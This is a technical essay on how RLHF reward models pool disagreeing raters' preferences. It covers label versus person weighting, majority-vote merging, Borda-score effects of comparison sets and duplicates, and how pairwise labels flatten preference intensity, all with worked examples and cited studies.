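A typical reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, which its last layer combines into one score. If that layer is linear, the reward is $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of coefficients. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this case and gives each rater a separate $\theta$.

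For label $k$, let $d_k$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let $z_k$ be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Fitting the pooled reward is then a logistic regression. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the condition that a weighted logistic regression satisfies at its solution $\hat\theta$, which in this notation is

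$$\sum_k w_k\, d_k \big(z_k - \sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_k)\big) = 0.$$

The prediction errors cancel out along every feature. Label weighting sets $w_k$ to 1 for every label, and person weighting sets it to $1/n_i$ for each label from rater $i$.

Now fit a separate reward to each rater's own labels and call its coefficients $\theta_i$. These satisfy the same condition on that rater's labels, so under label weighting $\sigma(\theta_i^\top d_k)$ can replace $z_k$ in the pooled condition:

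$$\sum_i \sum_{k \in i} d_k \big(\sigma(\theta_i^\top d_k) - \sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_k)\big) = 0.$$

The difference between two heights on the logistic curve is the horizontal distance between the two points times the average slope of the curve between them. Call this slope $s_k$. The bracket then equals $s_k\, d_k^\top(\theta_i - \hat\theta)$, and solving for $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_i n_i A_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i n_i A_i\, \theta_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k \in i} s_k\, d_k d_k^\top.$$

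This formula is the counterpart of Prais's identity. The pooled coefficients are an average of the raters' own coefficients, but each rater's weight is a matrix instead of a single number. That matrix is the rater's number of labels times $A_i$, which combines the logistic slope with how much the responses differed on each feature in the pairs the rater saw. The slopes depend on $\hat\theta$, so the weights can be computed only after the model is fitted.

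The ten-rater example has one feature, and $d_k$ is always 1. The average slope of the logistic curve is 0.181 for the frequent raters and 0.237 for the occasional ones, because the curve is flatter where preferences are stronger. Multiplying each slope by the group's number of labels gives weights of 800 × 0.181 = 145 and 200 × 0.237 = 47. The frequent raters therefore have 75% of the weight, compared with 80% of the labels. The pooled difference is the weighted average of the two groups' differences, 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.94.

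*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) proves that when effects differ between groups, a pooled linear regression converges to the same kind of matrix-weighted average. A group whose data vary more along some direction contributes more to the average in that direction.

The linear case is a simplification, because developers often train the whole network, not just the last layer. At the minimum of the loss, the identity still holds for the last layer given the learned features, but those features also depend on the labels.

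Features also determine which disagreements the reward model must resolve, since it always gives two responses with identical features the same reward. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, finer features lost less information about individual pairs but exposed more disagreement that no single score could fit. The overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

### Influence that depends on the attribute

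Because the weights are matrices, the raters with the most influence on one attribute may have little on another. Suppose some of the ten raters' pairs also differ in warmth. The two frequent raters mostly judge factual summaries, and the responses differ in warmth in only 20 of each rater's 400 pairs. The occasional raters judge personal conversations, and the responses differ in warmth in 20 of each rater's 25 pairs. If the warmer response is the longer one in half of these pairs, the fit can separate warmth from length. The frequent raters then supply 80% of the labels that provide information about length but only 40 of the 200 that provide information about warmth. As a result, the pooled reward mostly follows the frequent raters on length and the occasional raters on warmth.

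Person weighting removes $n_i$ from the formula but leaves $A_i$. With each person counting equally overall, the occasional raters' share of the influence on warmth rises further, to about 98% if the slopes are similar, because 80% of their labels bear on warmth and only 5% of the frequent raters' labels do. A developer who wants everyone to have equal influence on every attribute must also control which pairs each rater sees.

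The pairs each rater sees matter even more when attributes occur together. Suppose two raters both have a coefficient of 1 per cited source. The first rater doesn't care about length, while the second also has a coefficient of 1 per hundred words. The first rater only sees pairs in which one response has one more source and 100 more words, and prefers that response 73% of the time. The second only sees pairs in which one response has one more source and 200 more words, and prefers that response 95% of the time.

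The pooled fit matches both percentages exactly with a coefficient of −1 per source and +2 per hundred words, since −1 + 2 = 1 and −1 + 4 = 3. Of two equally long responses, the reward model therefore scores the one with fewer sources higher, although both raters prefer the one with more. Giving either rater more weight would not change the coefficients, because the fit already reproduces both raters' choices. If both raters judged both kinds of pair equally often, the coefficients would be +1.18 per source and +0.25 per hundred words, and the model would score the response with more sources higher.

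Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward can contradict a unanimous preference even when every rater judges every pair. Their proof uses six responses and two groups of raters who disagree about every pair except one. The two responses in that pair have almost the same features, so the pair has little effect on the total loss. The fitted coefficients therefore depend mostly on the contested pairs, where the differences are large, and they rank the agreed pair in the wrong order.

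This result holds for the logistic loss and a wide family of similar losses. It does not hold when the reward model can give each response any score regardless of its features, but such a model could not score new responses. Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have extended the result to richer families of reward functions. The result shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common, and perfect unanimity is rare in feedback data.

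Raters who click at random also get weight. Their coefficients are close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the second sum in the formula, but their labels still count in the first sum, which divides the second. Suppose an eleventh rater gives 1,000 random labels in the running example. Under label weighting, the longer response's win rate falls from 72% to 61%, and its reward lead falls from 0.94 to 0.45. This has roughly the same effect on the language model as doubling $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Under person weighting, the eleventh rater gets only one-eleventh of the weight, and the reward difference moves only from −0.08 to −0.07.

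Random ratings shrink the reward but cannot reverse it when there is only one attribute, while with several attributes they shrink some coefficients more than others. For example, if a rater who chooses at random only judges pairs that differ in length, length loses importance relative to warmth, which can change the ranking of a long, cold answer and a short, warm one. Developers sometimes add a penalty on large coefficients to the loss, which has a similar effect and enters the formula as another random rater would.

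### Majority votes before training

All this assumes that developers train on each rater's own labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, the standard practice is to merge the labels on each pair by majority vote first, which leaves the minority with no weight on that pair.

Merging each pair's labels by majority vote exaggerates whatever lean the pooled labels have. If each pair has three labels, and each label independently favours the longer response 72% of the time, the longer response wins the vote on 81% of pairs and its reward lead rises from 0.94 to 1.44. If each label favoured the longer response 48% of the time, it would win the vote on 47% of pairs. In a vote of three, a label decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens on 40% of pairs in the first case and 50% in the second. Raters who mostly judge pairs on which others agree therefore have less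 influence than their number of labels suggests.

When every rater judges every pair of responses, merging their judgments leads to the Copeland rule, a voting method that ranks each response by how many others it beats in head-to-head majority votes. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. The Copeland rule ranks A first because A beats both B and C by three votes to two.

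| | Share of labels won against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

If the labels are not merged and every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry model that gives each response its own score ranks the responses by average win rate. B comes first because the two minority raters prefer it to both alternatives and the majority ranks it second. After merging, the labels are that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. They would be the same if all five raters had ranked the responses A, B, C, so the minority's disagreement does not affect the reward model.

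Merging also discards the size of each majority, so every pair looks unanimous, even if the vote was three to two. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) explains that when all the labels on a pair agree, no finite reward difference minimises the loss, because a larger difference always fits slightly better. The size of the fitted reward then depends instead on factors such as how long training lasts and how strongly the developer penalises large coefficients.

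One argument for majority voting is that it always ranks a response first if that response beats every other in a majority vote, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. The ordinary fit does not guarantee this, as B's victory shows. They also argue that current practice is already close to majority voting, because most pairs have only one label, which is the majority's choice by default.

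That second argument is weaker than the first, because when only one rater labels a pair, the majority choice is that rater's choice. If every label in the ten-rater example belonged to a different pair, each of the frequent raters would decide 40% of the pairs alone. The reward model would be consistent with the recorded choices, but not necessarily with what most raters would have chosen.

Voting can also overrule a unanimous preference when the reward is linear in features. Ge and colleagues prove this for every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Such a rule treats a pair that everyone agrees on the same as one that 51% agree on, and sometimes no set of coefficients satisfies both majorities. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a version of the Copeland rule that first enforces all unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026)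 describes an algorithm for linear rewards that violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley-Terry fit, but how to run it efficiently with many responses remains an open question.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of merging by training reward models on merged labels and on all labels. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. On pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model trained on merged labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the one trained on all labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Merging thus made the reward model more decisive, even when most annotators saw no difference.

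Training on all labels did not solve the problem, however. Both reward models still predicted similar reward differences for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs with high agreement. Keeping the minority's labels lets them affect the fit, but it does not ensure that the model's predictions will reflect disagreement over a new pair.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Some developers go further than a majority vote and remove disagreement before they train. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded their average to a whole number. They then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three scores still spanned more than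 two points, and the 22% whose rounded average was zero.

Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −3, 1, 1 and 2. The average of all five is −0.4, which slightly favours the first response. But the dataset averages only the three most similar scores, 1, 1 and 2, which gives 1.33, so it records the second response as slightly better. The two annotators who strongly preferred the first response have no weight on this pair. A majority vote would also have overruled them.

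Under these rules, every pair that survives has at least three annotators who chose the same response, apart from the few pairs with fewer than three usable scores. Three scores on both sides of zero can span two points or less only if all of them are −1 or 1, and their average then rounds to zero, which eliminates the pair. A single dissenter among three annotators therefore eliminates the pair, while two dissenters among five may only have their own scores dropped.

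Wang and colleagues justify the filter as a way to remove outliers and uncertain labels. Their measure of agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first steps and to 0.878 after they removed zeros. This is weak evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate, because removing scores that disagree raises agreement whether those scores were mistakes or sincere preferences.

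Better evidence is that a reward model trained on the filtered data led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, with a score of 94.1%. But RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the designated winner from a pair of responses, such as correct and incorrect code, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles pairs on which reasonable people differ.

For those pairs, the filter changes the weights of attributes as well as of people. Zhang and colleagues found that individual taste and unclear prompts caused most of the disagreement in the original HelpSteer2 ratings, and that verbosity was the most common factor. The filter is therefore more likely to remove pairs whose annotators disagree about length. The reward model still learns a coefficient for length, but mainly from pairs where annotators agreed, and it applies that coefficient to the kinds of pairs the filter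 removed.

The raters are still unequal. Each annotator has one score per pair, but an annotator who judges 400 pairs takes part in sixteen times as many decisions as one who judges 25.

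## How the choice of responses and prompts adds further weights

A price index depends on its basket of goods as well as on how it weights households. If only food prices rise, an index that leaves out food shows no inflation under either plutocratic or democratic weights. A pooled reward likewise depends on which prompts and responses the raters saw. The responses usually come from language models, so the developer who picks the models also influences which responses raters compare.

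### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt, and suppose a developer draws both responses in every pair independently from the same distribution $D$. This distribution is the comparison set. The Borda score of a response $y$ is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a response drawn from the comparison set:

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z), \qquad P(y \succ z) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \succ z).$$

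Here $w_i$ is the weight of rater $i$, which equals the rater's share of the labels if everyone judges the same mix of pairs. The score averages over both raters and opponents, with each opponent $z$ weighted by $D(z)$. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) estimates it by dividing the number of comparisons a response won by the number it entered. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose 18th-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

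With unlimited labels and a separate score for every response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The proof takes two steps. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in $r(y)$ makes no difference, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the average win rate of $y$ in the data, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. The right side is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

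Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that a single set of Bradley-Terry scores had produced the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for reward models whose raters disagree. Their version uses uniformly drawn pairs and adds a penalty on large rewards, which does not change the order.

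The theorem assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution. If a developer compares strong responses mostly with other strong ones, the fitted scores account for the stronger opponents, so raw win rates no longer determine how the responses are ranked. The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, so the failures described in the previous section can also occur.

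Subtracting one Borda score from another shows when the comparison set matters:

$$B(y) - B(y') = \sum_z D(z)\,\big[P(y \succ z) - P(y' \succ z)\big].$$

If $y$ does better than $y'$ against every opponent, no choice of $D$ can reverse their order. When all raters share the same Bradley-Terry rewards, the order is always fixed in this way, because the response with the higher reward is more likely to win against any opponent. When raters disagree, $y$ may do better than $y'$ against some opponents and worse against others, so their order can depend on how often each opponent appears.

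### A third response that reverses the order

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses. The first two columns below show how much each type values each response, and the others show the win rates that follow from the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Value to first type | Value to second type | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
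|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 50% | 49.8% | 57.5% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 50.2% | 50% | 52.0% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 42.5% | 48.0% | 50% |

A and B almost tie when raters compare them directly, because each type of rater nearly always picks its own favourite. B is ahead by 0.4 points, but A does 5.5 points better against C than B does. If A and B are equally common in the comparison set, B has the higher Borda score when C makes up less than about 3.7% of the set, and A has the higher score when C makes up more. This is true even with unlimited labels. Average utility, the mean value that raters place on a response, does not depend on the comparison set and ranks B first.

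The reversal between 2% and 4% matters little in practice by itself, because the two scores are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other on both sides of it. The gap grows as C becomes more common. If all three responses are equally common, A scores 52.4% and B 50.7%, so A's reward is about 0.07 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that started equally likely to give either response would end up giving A about twice as often as B.

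A variation by Shirali and colleagues has a larger effect. They lower the value of C to 2 for both types, so it is still neither type's favourite. Without C in the data, B leads narrowly. When all three responses are equally common, A scores 62% and B 55%, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.32. Adding C therefore changes whether the language model will learn to prefer A or B.

### Electric cars and other survey questions

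Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to check whether real disagreements have this structure. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next car. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans and Republican leaners (45%), Democrats and Democratic leaners (48%), and everyone else (7%). They estimated how much each group valued each answer from the share of the group that chose it, then used these values to calculate how often each answer would beat each of the others.

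"Not too likely" had the highest Borda score when all answers were equally common in the comparison set, although every group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the comparison set's weight from some answers to others was enough to put a different answer first. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility.

The survey respondents did not compare pairs of answers, and the pairwise win rates depend on the researchers' model of choice. A question about people's own plans also doesn't need one answer that suits everybody. The example shows how Borda scores behave when the disagreement is realistic, but it does not test a reward model.

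Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so their results for all 1,519 questions from 19 surveys are more informative. In 306 of them, or 20%, some change to a comparison set with equal weights could alter the ranking of the answers, and in 136 the top answer could change. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the weight was enough. In the other 80% of questions, no comparison set that included every answer would have changed the order. They also found that Borda scores and average utility usually agreed, possibly because the political groups often answered alike. The comparison set is therefore likely to matter on a minority of questions, mainly those that divide raters.

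### Near-duplicate responses

A language model asked the same question many times tends to give a few answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that how many wordings of each answer a dataset contains depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as on what people like. But each extra wording raises that answer's share of the comparison set.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs a case in which adding a copy of one response changes the winner. 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 30% rank them B, C, A. When raters compare two responses that are adjacent in their own ranking, they choose the higher-ranked one 91% of the time. The table shows the Borda scores with all responses equally common, before and after the developer adds an exact copy of C.

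| | One copy of C | Two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| B | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| C | 47.0% | 47.8% |

The copy raises C's share of the comparison set from a third to a half. B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C only 45% of the time, so B overtakes A. The duplicate thus mainly helps the response that does well against it, rather than the duplicated response. Someone able to add responses to a dataset could exploit this by adding variants of an answer that tends to beat a rival.

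At the levels of a price index where spending sets the weights, listing two brands of the same cereal as separate goods splits the cereal's budget share between them and leaves the index unchanged. A pooled reward has no equivalent budget share to split, because each response gets weight from the number of times it appears.

Procaccia and colleagues propose a loss that divides the weight. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The uniqueness weight $w(y)$ is the share of this space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. Their loss multiplies the term for each pair by both responses' weights:

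$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The last term is a penalty on large rewards, with strength $\lambda$.

For example, suppose the space is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone, and the other two responses lose only a little. If the duplicate were closer still, the total would change even less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a duplicate's effect on the rewards shrinks towards zero as it approaches the original, provided that raters' preferences change gradually across the space.

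They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris that emphasised romance, art or food. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, whose tastes followed the same pattern as the rankings above, with romance in place of A, art in place of B and food in place of C. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the ordinary loss, the reward model scored romance highest. When a quarter of the descriptions were instead about restaurants, a near-duplicate of food, it scored art highest. With the weighted loss, the average reward of each topic hardly changed. The researchers designed the annotators and topics to produce the problem, and they note that the test does not measure how common it is in practice.

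The weighted loss still depends on a comparison set. It ranks responses by their average win rate, using $w(z)$ instead of $D(z)$, so it replaces the developer's sampled mix of responses with an even spread over the chosen space. That space has no natural boundaries, and an even spread over it may not resemble the answers people want or those a language model would give. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to find duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close. An embedding might place two medical answers close together because they differ only in the word "not", and the loss would then treat opposite advice as nearly redundant.

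Dong and colleagues point out that the reward model's features also determine which responses count as distinct. Coarse features merge paraphrases, but they can also merge answers that raters would want to distinguish.

### Who chooses the prompts

Raters sometimes choose the prompts too. According to Procaccia and colleagues, crowdworkers who provided data for Anthropic could talk to its language models about any topic they liked. When raters choose the topics, those who give the most labels also have the most influence over which subjects the reward model learns about. Similarly, households with large budgets affect the official basket through both how much they spend and what they buy.

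This influence differs from having more votes on a question that everyone judges. Let $m_g$ be the share of all labels that concern subject $g$, $n_{ig}$ the number of labels from rater $i$ on that subject, $n_g$ the total number on it, and $p_{ig}$ the rater's win rate for, say, the longer response. The pooled win rate is

$$P = \sum_g m_g \sum_i \frac{n_{ig}}{n_g}\, p_{ig}.$$

The inner sum counts votes within a subject, and $m_g$ sets how much the subject counts.

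The subject weights affect the reward model even when all raters have the same preferences. In a variant of the previous section's example, two raters write only programming prompts and give 400 labels each, while eight write only medical prompts and give 25 labels each. All ten prefer the longer answer 80% of the time on programming questions and 40% of the time on medical questions. If the reward model has a single coefficient for length, label weighting again gives the longer answer a win rate of 72% and a reward lead of 0.94. The reward model then favours longer medical answers, although all ten raters prefer the shorter answer to medical questions 60% of the time.

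Person weighting does not fix this. It lowers the pooled win rate to 48%, so the reward model slightly favours the shorter answer in every subject, including programming, where all ten raters prefer the longer one. Each result is wrong for one subject because the model uses a single coefficient for both.

A reward model that can learn a separate preference for each subject avoids the conflict. It would give longer programming answers a lead of 1.39 and shorter medical answers a lead of 0.41 under either weighting. The number of labels on a subject would then affect only the precision of its estimate. With 800 labels on programming and 200 on medicine, the standard errors would be about 0.09 and 0.14. Real reward models can learn such differences because they take the prompt as an input, but they also apply what they learn about one subject to others. A subject with few labels is more likely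 to be scored using preferences learned from a subject with many.

Raters who write their own prompts also have sole control over the subjects that only they ask about, which matters if raters disagree. If all ten raters judged a programming question equally often, the eight occasional raters would have 80% of the votes under person weighting, but they have no votes under any weighting on prompts that only the two frequent raters write and label. Self-written prompts also make it unclear why raters' choices differ. If the frequent raters choose longer answers more often than the others do, they may like length more, or they may ask questions that need longer answers. A developer can distinguish the two explanations by having everyone judge some of the same prompts and responses.

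## How pairwise choices flatten strong preferences

A pooled reward does not give equal weight to each unit of benefit, even if all raters judge the same pairs and count equally. A label records which response a rater prefers but not the preference intensity, or how much better that response is for the rater. Raters with stronger preferences choose more consistently, which affects the reward, but once a rater always picks the same response, a stronger preference has no further effect.

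### A strong minority against a mild majority

Suppose a quarter of raters prefer response A to response B by 4 units, and the rest prefer B to A by 1 unit. These are Bradley-Terry units, so a rater who prefers a response by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time.

| | Share of raters | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for A | 25% | +4 | 98.2% |
| Mild preference for B | 75% | −1 | 26.9% |
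| Average | | +0.25 | 44.7% |

A's average utility is 0.25 higher than B's. But A wins only 44.7% of the labels, so B's pooled reward is higher by log(55.3/44.7), or 0.21.

Pairwise choices flatten strong preferences because the logistic curve is steep near zero and almost flat for large differences. Increasing a rater's preference from 0 to 1 raises the chance of choosing the better response by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 3 to 4 raises the chance by only 3 points. A rater who prefers A by 4 therefore moves the win rate 48 points away from an even split, just over twice as far as a rater with a preference of 1. Three raters who each prefer B by 1 outweigh one who prefers A by 4, even though choosing A would gain that rater 4 units and lose the other three only 3 in total.

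No preference can move a rater's choices more than 50 percentage points from an even split. If the minority valued A over B by 400 units instead of 4, A would still win only 45.2% of the labels, and the pooled reward would favour B by 0.19. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70% of raters prefer one response by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by a much larger amount. The pooled reward favours the majority's choice however large the minority's preference is, so the loss in average utility has no upper limit.

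Spending has no such cap in a price index, and neither do label counts in a reward model, as the pooled win rate shows:

$$P = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\sigma(d_i).$$

Here $n_i$ is rater $i$'s number of labels, $N$ is the total number of labels, and $d_i$ is how much more the rater values A than B. The label count multiplies the output of the logistic function, while the intensity $d_i$ is its input. In the example, the minority could change the result by giving 44% more labels per person than the majority, but not by caring a hundred times as much. A reward model can therefore be plutocratic, in that raters who give more labels have more influence, while still limiting the influence of intensity.

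The same thing happens when the reward is linear in several features. Aouad and colleagues show that if the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled coefficients are proportional to a weighted average of the raters' coefficients, where each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is highest for raters who choose almost at random and lowest for those who nearly always have a clear preference.

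They overstate the effect when they conclude that, in the limit, the fit ignores the raters with the strongest preferences. As a rater's preferences grow stronger, the weight shrinks towards zero, but it multiplies coefficients that grow at the same rate. The rater's contribution therefore levels off at a positive size, as it does with two responses.

Strong preferences are flattened even if raters always pick the response they value more, because each label then records only which of the two responses the rater ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in this case, if all responses are equally common, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater's favourite therefore gets the same contribution to its score whether the rater finds it slightly or vastly better than the rest.

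### The medium-length summary

With more than two responses, this can favour a compromise that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of rater, who value summaries of different lengths as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
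| Win rate against medium | 49.7% | – | 49.7% |

The short and long summaries have the same average utility, which is higher than the medium summary's. But when either is compared with the medium summary, two of the three types prefer medium by 1 unit and the third prefers the alternative by 3. Pairwise choices reduce this threefold difference in intensity to less than a twofold difference in influence, so the two mild preferences together outweigh the strong one and the medium summary wins both comparisons.

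Medium wins by only 0.013 in fitted reward, and it would lose if the first two types valued their favourites at 5 instead of 4. The result is more robust when more raters are like the third type. If that type makes up 40% of raters and the other two 30% each, medium leads by 0.10 in reward, although its average utility is still 0.2 lower.

Even the original margin affects how often the language model gives each summary after the final stage of training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three summaries that start out equally likely, a model trained on the pooled reward would give the medium summary 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a model trained on average utility.

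Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of Borda scores, which favour options many people find acceptable over options that are some people's favourites. Critics of the Borda rule say it favours bland options, though a defender could reply that a compromise annoys fewer people. In the example, training on average utility gives the first two types their least favourite length about half the time.

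Shirali and colleagues tested how much this matters in a real reward model by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B on pairs of chatbot responses labelled by simulated raters. They designed three types of rater to disagree, with one preferring long texts, one short texts and one medium-length texts. Standard training on the pooled labels still produced a reward model that agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Some of the disagreements on the remaining 10.4% may be ordinary prediction errors.

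### Why anonymous choices do not reveal average utility

A better formula cannot solve the problem in general, because populations with different preferences can produce the same anonymous labels. A wins 44.7% of the labels both in the divided population above and in one where all raters prefer B to A by 0.21. Yet A's average utility is 0.25 higher than B's in the first population and 0.21 lower in the second, so any method that uses only these labels will rank A and B incorrectly for at least one of the populations.

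Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist whenever the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is not a straight line. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the impossibility for raters who always choose the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to every continuous model of choice.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If each rater judges the pair twice, choosing independently each time, 29.5% of raters in the divided population choose A both times, compared with 20.0% in the uniform one. Two labels per rater cannot distinguish every pair of populations, but Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences in some linear models.

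A developer who can recruit one rater of every type for each pair can even recover the average directly from the labels. Shirali and colleagues do this by using only the pairs on which all the types agree. Suppose the raters in the example are one member of the strong minority and three of the mild majority. All four choose A with probability $0.982 \times 0.269^3$, or 1.9%, and all four choose B with probability $0.018 \times 0.731^3$, or 0.7%. When they agree, they therefore choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the sum of their preferences ($4 - 1 - 1 - 1$). But they agree only 2.6% of the time, so the method discards more than 97% of the data.

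Anonymous labels are sufficient in the special case where raters' preferences spread symmetrically around the average, as in a bell curve. The response that wins more than half of the labels on a pair then always has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues assume this symmetry, so they replace the logistic loss with one that counts only how often the reward model ranks a pair in the same order as the rater. Fitting with the logistic loss can still go wrong under this assumption, because it also tries to match the size of each majority.

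In a test on 200 simulated people, whose answers came from a language model prompted with real survey responses, the standard fit disagreed with average utility on about 12% of 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses, and the new fit on about 8%. The simulated population did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But the method fails where flattening does the most harm, which is when a small group has much at stake and makes preferences lopsided. In the example with the strong minority, it would still choose B, because B wins most of the labels.

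### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates how much average utility a method can lose because of this missing information. It assumes that each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)$, where $\eta$ is the sharpness of choices. A rater with the strongest possible preference picks the better response 73% of the time at $\eta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\eta = 5$. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest.

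Suppose first that training may move the language model as far from its starting point as it likes. For the standard method, the distortion then grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most in proportion to $\eta^2$. No method that sees one label per rater can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses, and the standard method never does worse than the square of this number. The table turns these bounds into shares of the best achievable average utility.

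| Sharpness $\eta$ | Most that any method can guarantee | Least that the standard method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

The formula divides the slope of the logistic curve at zero by its average slope between no preference and the strongest possible one. It measures how much more a weak preference counts, per unit of utility, than the strongest one. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and a fifth of raters value one special response at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the remaining raters value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every response then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the labels barely distinguish them. With many responses, a method that can only guess will almost always miss the special one, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

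These bounds do not cover ordinary training, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. With a limit on that distance, the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and it is unbounded if the developer can choose any distribution of pairs.

The proof of the exponential result uses three responses, A, B and C. Take $\eta = 10$, and suppose almost all raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 2 in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data is against C, which beats both A and B almost every time. The majority's preference for A over B barely affects how often each wins against C, because the curve is nearly flat that far from zero. B's few supporters give it slightly more wins against C, so its reward is higher than A's. If the starting model almost never produces C, training can do little except shift probability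 between A and B, and it shifts it toward B, although A's average utility is about 500 times higher.

In this case, flattening favors a tiny minority over nearly everyone else. But the example is extreme, because C must be about 21,000 times as common as A or B in the comparison set and almost absent from the starting model's output. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how bad the standard method can be when the compared responses come from the starting model. All these figures describe worst cases and do not predict the loss in a typical dataset.

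### Inferring intensity from response time

When preferences are strong, choices no longer show how strong they are, but the time people take to choose still may. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording this time and using it to estimate average utility from anonymous labels.

The drift-diffusion model is a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A rater accumulates noisy evidence about which of two responses is better. The total drifts towards the better response at an average rate $v$, the first response's utility minus the second's. The rater chooses the first response if the total reaches $b$ before $-b$, and the second if it reaches $-b$ first. The chance of choosing the first response is then $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model.

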